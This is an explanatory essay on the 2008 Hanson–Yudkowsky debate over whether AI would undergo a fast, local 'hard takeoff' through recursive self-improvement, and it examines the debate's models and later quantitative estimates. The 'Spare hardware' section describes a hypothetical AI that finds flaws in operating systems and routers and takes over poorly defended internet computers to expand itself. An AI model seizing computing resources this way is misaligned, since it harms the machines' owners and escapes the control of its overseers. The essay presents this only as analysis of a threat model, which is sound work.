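# Yudkowsky's 2008 Argument for a Hard Takeoff through Recursive Self-Improvement

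## The 2008 posts and the claim they defend

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability or below to far beyond it within weeks or hours. In a soft takeoff, the same change happens gradually enough for people and institutions to respond. The idea behind both goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued in a series of blog posts in November and December 2008 that the explosion would be sudden and would happen inside a single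 system. The posts contain one of the best-known arguments for this view.

Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him. The two had already argued about the subject there in June. Hanson reopened it on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", a thought experiment about a firm whose tools improve one another until the firm can take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

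For the first two weeks Yudkowsky wrote mostly about the origin of life and the evolution of brains. Hanson grew impatient and on 21 November asked him to "directly make your key argument", which Yudkowsky did in the posts discussed here.

| Date (2008) | Post | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | "Cascades, Cycles, Insight..." | Steady effort can still produce sudden jumps |
| 1 December | "Recursive Self-Improvement" | An AI that rewrites its own algorithms will either stall or explode |
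| 2 December | "Hard Takeoff" | Spare computing power and fast chips add to the jump |
| 3 December | "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality" | The gains will stay inside one system |
| 5 December | "Sustained Strong Recursion" | A feedback loop has to keep repeating to change the curve of growth |

The two men debated again in person in June 2011. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the case in a technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which opens with Good's paper. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up Hanson's gradualist side of the debate and revisited some of his arguments in 2018.

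### What "fast" and "local" mean

In "Recursive Self-Improvement" Yudkowsky wrote that a "fast, local increase in capability" was likely at some point in the development of AI. He nicknamed the event "FOOM", after the sound of an explosion. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant inside one AI system or project. The resulting system would be far cleverer than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, which the AI might bootstrap by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory with a 72-hour turnaround. He ruled out a weaker reading, in which the AI has the intelligence of a human genius but no means of acting on the physical world.

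The claim gives no date, and critics disputed two separate parts of it. Yudkowsky observed that most people who rejected the scenario rejected its speed, whereas Hanson rejected its locality. Hanson had projected, from the growth rates that followed the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, that the next great transition would leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly is about 4,000 times larger after a year. But Hanson expected the growth to spread across many firms and countries, with no single project leaving the rest behind. Yudkowsky conceded that change could also be local and slow, if programmers with only partial insight pushed one system smoothly up to average human ability. Evidence about speed is therefore little help in judging locality, and someone who accepts a very rapid transition has not yet accepted a hard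 takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense.

On 18 November Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 10 percent. Yudkowsky did not give a figure in reply, but he named outcomes that his analysis ruled out. A self-improving AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor should programmers be able to push an AI well past human level and see it keep improving smoothly, with no explosion. He also thought it wrong to expect a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and grow rich together, which was his best guess at what Hanson had in mind.

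Much of the disagreement was about method. Yudkowsky thought that a new kind of cause makes old trend lines a poor guide, and that the best anyone can do is picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. He called this the "weak inside view". Using it, he could conclude that progress should speed up when the researchers think a million times faster, but not by how much. Hanson replied that inventing new concepts is too easy, and that people should test a concept on familiar cases before using it to forecast the far future. He preferred the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on other systems.

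Both positions have weaknesses. Hanson's series has only a handful of transitions, and he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky said he was not offering numbers, but "weeks or hours" is a rough estimate, and it has to come from the details of how an AI would improve because the weak inside view alone cannot supply it.

### What sets the pace of a search

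Yudkowsky treated evolution, human thought and AI as examples of one process, optimization: the search for good solutions among a vast number of bad ones. Jumble the parts of a car at random and the result will almost never be a vehicle of any kind. An optimizer is whatever makes such an unlikely arrangement likely. In "Life's Story Continues", posted on 21 November, he split the speed of an optimizer into three quantities:

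- **Slope** is the number of better solutions close to the current one, and how much better they are. A steep slope means plenty of low-hanging fruit.
- **Resources** are what the search has to spend, such as the computing power available to a program or the number of animals in an evolving population.
- **Efficiency** is how much searching a given amount of resources buys. It depends on the optimizer's design and, in the case of a mind, on its knowledge.

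The history of life supplies examples. Cells steepened the slope because a membrane kept the products of useful chemistry in one place, which allowed a division of labour. A bigger population adds resources. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the calculation, that the pace of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size until every available mutation turns up in each generation. Sex changed efficiency because it altered the search procedure itself by shuffling genes between lineages. Over most of evolutionary history, resources and efficiency stayed roughly constant, so on this account the slope explains most of the variation in pace. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would repeatedly raise its own efficiency. Yudkowsky called this case recursion and wrote equations for it.

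The scheme's weakness is that nobody has units for any of the three. Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that he would need a close fit to predict a doubling time, but not to ask whether the curves fall in the narrow range that permits a soft takeoff. The second question is probably not easier, though, because judging that a range is narrow requires some idea of how the possible curves are distributed.

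### Cascades

The first three of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect sudden jumps appear in his post of 24 November, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. A cascade occurs when one development opens the way to another of a different kind. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, yet the gap in what they can do is enormous. Yudkowsky guessed that in the human line, modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, which made language possible, which in turn produced politics and rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He did not insist on this order. He argued that natural selection could have produced the gap without speeding up, and wrote that our ancestors "fell up the stairs" while walking at a constant rate.

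Farming is the better-documented example. It multiplied the human population perhaps a hundredfold, but Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially without writing. Farming's later effects mattered more. Settled, repetitive work led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records developed into writing. Food surpluses supported cities, where a person could spend a whole life on one subject. He suspected that this specialization was worth more than the step from one hunter-gatherer to a hundred farmers occasionally pondering the same question.

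Hanson accepted that writing was part of the cascade but denied that it could have been the main cause of faster growth. He had pointed out in June that few people could write and that what they wrote did little for farming. He thought professional specialisation was a more promising cause, though still hard to see in the evidence. The dispute doesn't refute the general point that steady effort can produce an uneven record, but that point gives little help with prediction. Yudkowsky admitted that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult, and that the rise of human intelligence is a single example, produced by a process very unlike human thought. Both of his cascades were also sudden only compared with what came before, and the human one took millions of years.

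### Cycles and the Chicago reactor

A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its next input. Yudkowsky argued that such a regular process can still produce surprises, and his example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

The reactor was a pile of alternating layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which escape while others split more uranium atoms. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. A burst of N neutrons becomes about N × kⁿ neutrons after n rounds. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

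On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began to withdraw the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. Each time they pulled it out a little further, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. Below k = 1 every chain of fissions eventually dies out, so the stray neutrons always present in uranium can sustain only a limited level of activity. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep rising. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run, growing about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings.

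In that run k was 1.0006, at which a burst doubles in about 1,155 rounds. If k had been 0.9994, about a tenth of one percent lower, a burst would have halved in about as many rounds and the pile would have done nothing remarkable. Adding the 57th layer greatly changed how the pile behaved.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast. The Chicago pile's output took two minutes to double because some neutrons emerge only after a delay, which gave Fermi plenty of time to shut it down. Yudkowsky added on 3 December that when a reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons, its output can double in a tenth of a second at the same k of 1.0006. For an AI to take off in hours, each improvement must lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar value, and each round of improvement must be short.

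Under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader whom others in the comments call Tyrrell questioned whether there was any reason to think that AI has such a threshold. Tyrrell agreed that the reactor is a good example of a cycle causing a sudden change, but wrote that Hanson had never denied that such cycles exist, and that Yudkowsky had not shown where Hanson's reasoning overlooked one. The comparison could even favour Hanson, since Fermi drew an exact prediction from a powerful model, and Hanson was the one in this debate claiming to have an established theory. Another reader replied that Fermi had described a mechanism, whereas Hanson had merely drawn a rough line through a few historical events. The same reader granted that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either, so the story supported only the claim that a takeoff was plausible. That seems right, because the reactor shows that a small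 change in a cause can have a large effect, but it gives no evidence about the value of k in AI research.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Every fission is like every other, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be a new invention. He therefore did not expect a self-improving AI to grow along a smooth curve at a rate anyone could calculate. He suggested ignoring the details and asking for the AI's "average neutron multiplication factor", k. But an average can obscure whether k stays above 1, which is the point in dispute. If the easy improvements come first, k may start above 1 and then drop below it, and the reaction dies out however quickly it began. People kept using the analogy, and *Why AI may not foom*, a critical post from 2013, examined it as a takeoff model in its own right.

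Economics might have offered a measured substitute for k, namely the number of discoveries it takes to produce a new one. Yudkowsky first wrote that economists do not study where discoveries come from. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the literature on "endogenous growth", which treats innovation as something an economy produces. He read some of it and was unimpressed. In one well-known model, new ideas arise from combining old ones. If researchers combine N ideas three at a time, there are N!/(3!(N−3)!) possible combinations, or 161,700 for a hundred ideas. The model implies that the world is short of people to explore ideas, not of ideas. Yudkowsky objected that any theory with more ideas than explorers would fit the same history, so the formula added nothing to the explanation. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought his own abstractions were any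 better supported. On this point they were not, and neither man had a measurement of k.

### Insight

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve. His standard example is calculus. Before Newton, each problem about motion or curves needed its own trick, but calculus gave one method for solving a huge number of them. Evolution mostly cannot find insights, because it tests only small variations on what already exists. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then separately the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and general addition no longer brings any advantage. The nearest thing to an insight in biology is perhaps the ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than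 the first organisms that had it needed.

One insight can lead to others in a cascade, but insights do not form a cycle, in which repeating the same steps brings further gains. Nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. Insights matter to the argument because they change efficiency abruptly, so a research group that understands something deep about intelligence could pull away from groups that do not. Yudkowsky expected the AI itself to jump in ability when it became able to do AI theory, the work its designers had been doing.

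Hanson replied that insights differ enormously in scope. He thought they probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and very few as broad as calculus, and that the small ones stay useful only as long as their narrow subject does. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth more than all the rest, because a city works well by getting thousands of details right, and he saw no reason to expect a master theory of minds either. Calculus shows that very broad insights exist in mathematics, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could show in 2008 whether intelligence has a similarly broad insight behind it or only a long list of details.

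## Self-modification: why Yudkowsky expected either a stall or an explosion

An insight can make an AI's ability jump once, but the jumps continue only if each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky thought this would happen when an AI began rewriting its own thinking algorithms. In his 1 December post, "Recursive Self-Improvement", he argued that such an AI would either run out of improvements almost at once or improve explosively. He thought a gradual rise was very unlikely.

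### The five levels

A bridge stands because engineers know about gravity, because earlier people worked out how to do science, and because evolution built brains capable of both. Yudkowsky sorted causes like these into five levels and admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary.

| Level | In humans | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | The programmers, and later the AI itself |
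| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, such as those of the visual cortex | The AI's thinking algorithms |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out, such as science and mathematics | The same |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | The same |
| Object | A particular problem, such as building a bridge | The same |

Suppose someone asks a programmer to write a chess program. The programmer uses knowledge of chess, metaknowledge about solving programming problems, and a brain that natural selection produced. A sufficiently advanced AI could do the job in much the same way, except that human programmers would have designed its thinking algorithms.

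Suppose the AI is asked for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. It can treat this like any other object-level problem. But its own memory runs on X, so it can install the better algorithm it finds and use the improved memory on the next problem, which may be another part of its own design. Object-level work has then become metacognitive work. Yudkowsky called this loop recursive self-improvement.

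A reader, Hal Finney, asked what "better" means for a memory algorithm. Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and that if it didn't, human programmers would still be doing most of the work. Another reader raised the harder problem that a working AI would probably consist of a small, already efficient program and a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own neurons. This describes today's neural networks fairly well. Such an AI can still improve how its successors learn, but training a successor takes much longer than editing a line of code.

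Many people told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself in this way, since farming fed more inventors and science taught them to invent better. He replied that inventing science is different from rewriting your neurons, because the brain's algorithms had stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years while knowledge accumulated. He thought people underrate these algorithms because nobody can observe their own, and that the way to see them vary is to compare humans with chimpanzees. He also cited early AI programs that stored facts as networks of linked concepts. Researchers filled them with "knowledge" at great expense but got no intelligence, because nothing in the programs could use the knowledge.

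Hanson commented that almost anything can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on the abstractions used to describe it. Growth through one channel had opened others before, so the question was how closely an AI redesigning itself resembled those cases. Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to include the feedback loop was a weak basis for extrapolating past trends.

### From a bond to engineers who run on their own chips

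Yudkowsky's mathematics begins with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after t years is y = mt, a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of earning depends on the total so far:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

Here m is the interest rate and y starts at 1. The general recipe is to replace a process that follows y = f(t) with one that follows dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky meant this to illustrate how a feedback loop affects growth, not to describe a real self-improving AI.

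Four days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he added that the loop has to keep repeating. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond paying $500 now earns $100,500, but the total still rises in a straight line. He tested for recursion by imagining $10,000 falling from the sky. If a person invests half of any money they find, the windfall raises their later earnings, which in turn raise the earnings after that, whereas it makes no lasting difference to the curve for someone who buys $100 of bonds every year regardless.

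One commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky applied his test and guessed that if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had sealed machines from 2018, the 18-month doubling time would shift by about a month. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and a former employee named Jed did. Jed wrote that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power, because engineers depend on physical simulations to find the circuits that limit a chip's speed. He estimated that computers from ten years ahead might make design cycles hundreds of times faster, although he assumed no gain in the manufacturing process, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea chip design relied so heavily on simulation.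 If Jed was right, part of the loop had already closed by 2008, but growth had stayed roughly exponential.

To show what a much stronger loop would do, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers were uploads, software copies of human brains, running on the chips they designed. With human researchers, chip speed follows s = e^t. He supposed that what really counts is the time researchers experience, y, and uploads experience time at a rate set by the speed of their chips. So

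dy/dt = s = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C. The same thing is easier to see in steps. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and the whole infinite series adds up to 36 months. (If the engineers moved to each slightly faster chip the moment it existed, the equation would reach infinity after about 26 months.)

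Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It makes the researchers faster but not smarter, and greater intelligence was the part that interested him most. It also ignores the extra researchers that cheaper computing would make possible. Infinite computation in a finite time is also impossible under known physics. Chip technology might stagnate along the way, though faster thinkers would get through the delay sooner. For engineers running at 64 times human speed, ten years of their own time without progress would take about two calendar months.

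In the comments, Hanson said he had taken "recursion" to mean a loop in which each growth factor promotes the next, and that such loops need not accelerate. If it meant changing the equation instead, he said, nobody had shown which AIs would undergo the change. He added that the model left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that a recursive process whose output is flat can "bottleneck for a billion years". The outcome therefore depends on the function f, and the uploads are not evidence about f, because Yudkowsky assumed that theirs was exponential.

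### Evidence on returns

Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence about f. Although natural selection works without insight, successive advances in brains did not take longer and longer. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not require a vastly bigger brain. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our build, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better brain designs had met no diminishing returns "up to at least the human level", and had probably met slightly accelerating ones.

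The evidence is suggestive but thin. Calling returns constant requires some way to judge that two steps are equally large, and nobody has a unit for measuring the distance from *habilis* to *erectus*. Deliberate design might also meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not, as Yudkowsky himself mentioned. In 2013 he called the *erectus* comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though he said that a fuller analysis led to roughly the same conclusion.

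Yudkowsky took his examples of stalling from software. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. An optimizing compiler can process its own source code and become perhaps 50 percent faster, but a second pass yields no further gain. Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, used rules of thumb and could modify them, including the rules for making modifications. Some of the new rules worked noticeably better and led to a few further improvements, but then the improvements stopped. Yudkowsky thought both programs stalled because they were far weaker than their programmers and could find only a few improvements. He expected a young AI to stall in the same way unless its programmers kept improving it until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others.

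### The keyhole

Yudkowsky argued that constant evolution had produced steady or accelerating progress in brains, and that constant brains had produced roughly exponential progress in technology. (In a postscript he became less confident that knowledge itself, as distinct from the output of goods, had grown exponentially.) If the end of this chain fed back into its beginning, as when an AI improves itself, he thought the result "should either flatline or blow up". He thought an AI would pass through the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" only if its returns diminished in exactly the right way.

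The mathematics doesn't support the word "narrow". The equation dy/dt = y^p, starting from y = 1, illustrates why, though it isn't a model of any real AI. The exponent p measures how strongly present ability drives further gains.

- With p = 0.5, y is 36 at t = 10.
- With p = 0.9, it is 1,024.
- With p = 1, growth is exponential and y is about 22,000.
- With p = 1.1, y becomes infinite at t = 10.

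For every p between 0 and 1, y keeps growing without stalling or exploding. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that with sublinear returns, the recursive version of a process would be slower than the original. Taken literally, this is wrong. The process y = √t reaches about 3.2 at t = 10, while its recursive version, the p = 0.5 case, reaches 36. Recursion can therefore turn a slowing process into a steadily growing one even with diminishing returns, which is roughly what a soft takeoff requires.

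Yudkowsky gave a better defence in the comments on his next post. By "keyhole" he meant progress on a human timescale. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, and he likewise expected most possible rates of AI progress to look either frozen or instantaneous to us. The test above doesn't rule out this reading, because the equation doesn't set a timescale, so the 36-fold gain could take ten years or ten seconds.

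But the claim now depends on how likely each speed is, which has little to do with recursion. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that the AI starts on the human timescale, because people do all the early work on it, and that it still depends on the human economy for parts for a while afterwards. This weakens the claim because a process that begins at our pace and speeds up smoothly has to pass through the intermediate speeds, so the question is how long it spends there.

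Phil Goetz, another reader, called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in the post. He thought it convincing only if nothing in the process acted to slow progress as it sped up, which seemed unlikely to him. Yudkowsky asked for an example of such negative feedback other than diminishing returns. The best he could think of was bureaucracy, which expands in good times and slows the economy, but he attributed that to human stupidity and conflicting incentives and saw no reason why an AI would tolerate an equivalent. However, some possible kinds of negative feedback don't depend on human failings. For example, a system may become more complicated as it improves, until the work of understanding it grows faster than its ability to do that work.

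### Later attempts to measure the returns

By 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky was treating it as an open problem whether an AI could keep getting good returns from using its improvements to make further ones. He set out three positions using k, the multiplication factor from the Chicago reactor.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". For example, if an amount of work w improves the AI only by log(w), reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing. For w = 1,000, the first round yields about 6.908 and every later round about 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, the result is a "combustion", in which AIs gradually speed up the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an "explosion". Yudkowsky still defended the explosion, but he wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and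 say which historical observations would refute it. In 2008 he had been tempted to say that history already ruled out combustion.

Researchers at the organisation Forethought later tried to use data to estimate the returns. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems did all AI research while the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. In their simplest example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AIs. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 8 months.

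Eth and Davidson's key quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the AIs' research output is proportional to the quality of their software, total research R follows dR/dt = kR^r, which is the test equation above with r in place of p. The threshold is again 1. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r = 3, each later doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson thought roughly comparable to the pace of AI progress when they wrote. Their "fizzle" is therefore closer to a soft takeoff than to Eurisko's fizzle.

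The research group Epoch AI had estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjusted upwards for improvements that these figures did not cover, and their best guess was roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They concluded that a software-only explosion was plausible and could produce far more advanced AI within months.

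The largest problem with these estimates is that they come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. With fixed hardware, r might be much lower. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs and that small experiments often predict the results of large ones, but we can't tell from either point how much r would fall. A later essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that again fall on both sides of 1, and warns that the measures of research effort and progress behind them are very imperfect. We can't yet tell from the data whether to expect Yudkowsky's explosion or a gradual rise.

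Economists usually model the growth of an AI's capability A as dA/dt = kA^p. Under this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) showed that this result depends on the form of the equation. If dA/dt = A log(A), capability grows much faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

A more serious difficulty is that real improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proved that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If rounds have a minimum length, no gain per round is large enough. Yudkowsky's uploaded engineers meet both conditions because each round takes half as long as the one before, as in a nearly identical model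 that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. But if a new chip always takes at least a month to produce, the engineers' progress settles into one doubling a month, the slow end of the range that Hanson had projected for the world economy.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. He also warns against reading too much into the shape of a curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard chess rating, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of winning have grown roughly exponentially. The warning applies equally to Yudkowsky's claim that brains improved at a steady or accelerating rate.

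None of this rules out a hard takeoff, since Yudkowsky never predicted a curve that literally goes to infinity. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. But a takeoff within hours also needs short rounds of improvement. In Ord's examples, replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving the main training stage of a model takes months, and redesigning the software around the model takes seconds. He expects the quickest loops to stop producing gains soon if the model itself stays the same. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 edits its own source code, so it might combine short rounds with large gains. An AI that needs months to train each successor could not take off in hours unless it first found a way to shorten the training.

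## Speed, hardware and copying, and whether one system would pull ahead

Even an AI that needs months to train a successor might gain ability suddenly in other ways. In his post "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky described two that don't require rewriting algorithms. The AI could think at the speed of computer chips, and it could spread onto a large amount of spare hardware. He expected both to add to the gains from self-improvement and thought spare hardware might also trigger those gains. Hanson's main objection was still that the gains would not stay within one system.

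### Thinking at chip speed

A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second. Processors in 2008 ran at about 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second, which is 20 million times faster. Yudkowsky cited a rule of thumb from neuroscience that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. He suspected that most of this parallel work is looking up stored answers, because the brain has no time to work them out. If so, a medium-sized cluster of computers might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. Researchers already had fast machines but did not know how to make them think, so he expected a sudden jump in capability when somebody found out.

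But 20 million is the ratio between the speeds of two components. It doesn't show how much faster a machine would think, because one processor step does a tiny piece of arithmetic and nobody knew how many such steps a thought would take. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had also misjudged the brain's parallelism. The reader argued that the brain has no separate memory full of ready answers, and that its parallel activity is real computation, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, much like a graphics chip's.

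AI has since developed along the lines of the reader's comparison. Neural networks run on graphics chips and their successors, which do thousands of multiplications at once. Language models usually write tens or hundreds of words a second, while a person speaks two or three. That advantage is large, but it is closer to a hundredfold than 20-million-fold, and it doesn't shorten laboratory tests.

### Spare hardware

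Yudkowsky compared the growth of our ancestors' brains, about fivefold over five million years, with an AI spreading onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then reads the machine code of operating systems and routers, finds their flaws, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. It might instead get the hardware legally, by selling something in nearly unlimited demand and renting machines with the proceeds. Either way, it would exploit a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that an AI could suddenly put to use.

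The benefit of extra computing power depends on the software. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, examined vast numbers of possible moves, and programs of that kind need exponentially more computing power to keep improving steadily. Human players improve roughly in proportion to the hours they study, which Yudkowsky attributed to their learning the game's regularities. He placed his imaginary AI somewhere in between and guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. The fifty-year plan would then take five years, which would still not be a hard takeoff.

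Yudkowsky thought runaway growth might come after the AI gained 10,000 times as much hardware, because each later improvement to its code would do more work and lead to more further improvements. He compared this to adding uranium to an atomic pile. The physics stays the same, but each neutron passes through more uranium and is more likely to split an atom, so the multiplication factor k can rise above 1.

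A small nuclear pile dies out because many of its neutrons escape, and a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them. Yudkowsky compared AI to such a pile but did not say what a small AI loses in the same way. If extra hardware only speeds up research by, say, ten times, the AI goes through the same history in a tenth of the time, and a process that was going to stall just stalls sooner. To set off a runaway process, the hardware has to make some new kind of progress possible, perhaps by allowing large experiments that the original thousand processors could never have run. That is plausible for modern AI, where developers often can't tell whether a method works until they try it at scale. But the home computers in Yudkowsky's example would be poorly suited to such experiments, because training a large model takes specialised chips with very fast connections between them.

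### One larger mind or many copies

In "Hard Takeoff" the AI mostly expands as a single mind. Yudkowsky saw little value in adding separate minds instead. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together do not equal one human. He doubted that a thousand scientists who talk to each other could match one scientist who had read all their papers and could connect the contents directly. If dividing thought among several brains were more efficient, he wrote, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. One reader granted that evolution had no smooth path to a four-headed ape, but thought it could have produced two arguing halves of one brain, so the argument kept some force.

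Yudkowsky also argued that making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers. Managers of software projects know that a hundred times as many people achieve less than the same people would in a hundred times as long. A project with faster chips can have either faster researchers or more of them, so he argued that the chips must help at least as much as the extra time would. Hanson replied that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training into one quantity of labour, but he agreed that a model could treat speed separately.

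The argument from copied workers appears in other posts in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, about brain emulations, or "ems". In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November, Hanson supposed that dozens of groups would try to build an em once spending a billion dollars gave a 1 percent chance of success. He did not expect the winner to be much more than a year ahead. It would cut the cost of running its ems, mostly through many small savings, and then rent them out. Hanson thought the winner might earn trillions, but that leaks and competition would keep it from taking over the world.

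Carl Shulman, one of the guest authors, replied the same day that the winner could put its ems to work on making better ems. Shulman wrote s for the researcher-years already spent on the design, h for the project's hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

where e itself rises with s. Thousands of human engineers had been making decent progress up to this point. A government that handed over a large part of its server farms could replace them with millions of copies of the best ones, all sharing the same aims. If research divided up perfectly, a thousand times as many workers would do a year's work in under nine hours. Yudkowsky's own remarks about software projects are a reason to doubt that it would, although ems could also run faster than people.

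Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that a firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the rent they could have earned, so they cost the firm as much as they would cost anyone else. Yudkowsky said the firm would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail" and that its advantage would keep growing. Shulman added that a firm that sold the technology would soon lose its secret, and could gain far more by improving the ems in private first. James Miller, the other guest author, argued that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Hanson also doubted that the copies would stay united, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight.

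The AI companies of 2026 rent out their models and also use them for their own research, often before release. Hanson was right that the rental income is hard to refuse, but the companies have not had to choose between earning it and using the models for research.

### Why the gains might stay in one system

On 16 November Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He said leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins make the next one easier, and shrink when information leaks and when competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, chiefly the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its next input. They therefore disagreed mainly about which factors would be strong in AI.

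Hanson argued from history. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because almost nothing that humans discovered could pass to chimpanzees. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He wrote on 4 December that he expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

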